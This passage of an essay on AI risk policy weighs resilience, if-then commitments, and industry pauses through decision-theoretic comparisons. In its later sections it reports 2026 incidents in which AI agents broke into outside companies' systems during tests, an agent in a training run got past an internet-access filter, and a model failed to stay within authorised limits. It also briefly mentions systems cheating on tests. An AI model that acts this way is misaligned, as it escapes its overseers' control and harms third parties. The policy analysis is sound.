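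They recommend *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it when it happens. It includes better defences against cyberattacks, early warning of accidents, and more technical expertise in government. They oppose policies that try to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because a failure at one of them could then do enormous damage. They favour resilience because it is robust to uncertainty about AI progress. Strong computer security, for example, is worth having whether AI reaches a plateau or improves quickly.

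Resilience is attractive for ordinary accidents and criminal misuse, but less convincing if an explosion could cause harm from which nobody recovers. In the invented table, preparing has the smallest maximum regret only if it limits the loss in an explosion to less than 9. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that such an explosion is unlikely, but their case then depends partly on a forecast, which they wanted to avoid. A better reply would be evidence that defences can keep up with rapidly improving attackers.

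### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a way to postpone expensive measures without simply waiting. A company or government promises to have specified safeguards in place if an AI system reaches a specified level of ability, and to delay development or release if the safeguards are not ready. For example, if a system could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to stop ordinary users from getting that help.

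Such a promise is an adaptive policy with a signpost. It needs only a conditional forecast, so people who expect the dangerous ability in two years can agree to it. People who think the ability will never come can agree too, because they expect the promise to require almost nothing of them.

The signpost has to come early enough, however. Suppose the safeguards take a year to build. If METR's time horizon doubles every 89 days, it will grow about seventeenfold in that year, so the signpost would have to be set at about one seventeenth of the dangerous horizon. If it doubles every 207 days, the signpost could be set at somewhat less than a third of the dangerous horizon. The timing of a commitment therefore depends on the forecast rate of progress, even if the commitment names no date. The test must also be reliable near the threshold, which is difficult when systems cheat or when the tasks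 become too easy to measure their abilities.

The promise must also hold under competition. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. If one pauses alone, the total falls from 10 per cent to 8 at best, and may not fall at all if its customers and researchers move to the other four. Either way, the company bears the whole loss from pausing. Beyond a threshold, the old pledge worked like maximin, because it put avoiding a disaster ahead of any commercial loss. The new policy is closer to minimax regret, because it also counts the loss from stopping while less careful rivals continue.

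That reasoning may be sound for one company, but it makes the commitment much less valuable to everybody else, because outsiders can rely much less on a pledge that also depends on the company's own view of its lead than on one that depends only on a test result. If all five companies reason this way, none of them will pause, even if each would prefer that they all did. A law or agreement binding all five would solve this problem, provided that somebody could check compliance.

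### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did pause some work in the summer of 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

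In Hansson's terms, the incidents turned a mere possibility into something specific. Before July, a sceptic could counter the scenario "AI agents might escape from a test and attack other companies" with an equally unsupported one. Afterwards, there were logs to study. These logs are evidence about escapes from tests, but only indirect evidence about an intelligence explosion.

The pauses were limited and temporary, so they fit an adaptive policy better than maximin, which would have required stopping for as long as any disaster remained possible. After seeing a warning sign, the companies gave up a few weeks of progress to strengthen their controls. When a delay sacrifices little progress and the next accident might be much worse, minimax regret and expected value both tend to favour delaying.

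*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The evaluators are the most robust part of the plan, because they would provide useful information whether AI progress plateaus, continues gradually or accelerates explosively, and a company loses little by accepting them even if its rivals don't. Coordinating the pace works only if rivals join, and its value depends much more on how dangerous the next systems are.

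Others would fill in the table differently. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Donald Trump said that the United States would not slow down. His position makes sense if falling behind China would be the worse disaster, so precaution can again support either choice. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

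OpenAI paused work again in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, soon reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

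According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The condition in this if-then commitment is vague, because nobody outside the company can check when it has become confident. A condition such as "when independent testers have tried for 30 days to get an agent past the filter, and failed" would be easier to check. Rivals would also know how long they might have to wait if they agreed to stop on the same terms.
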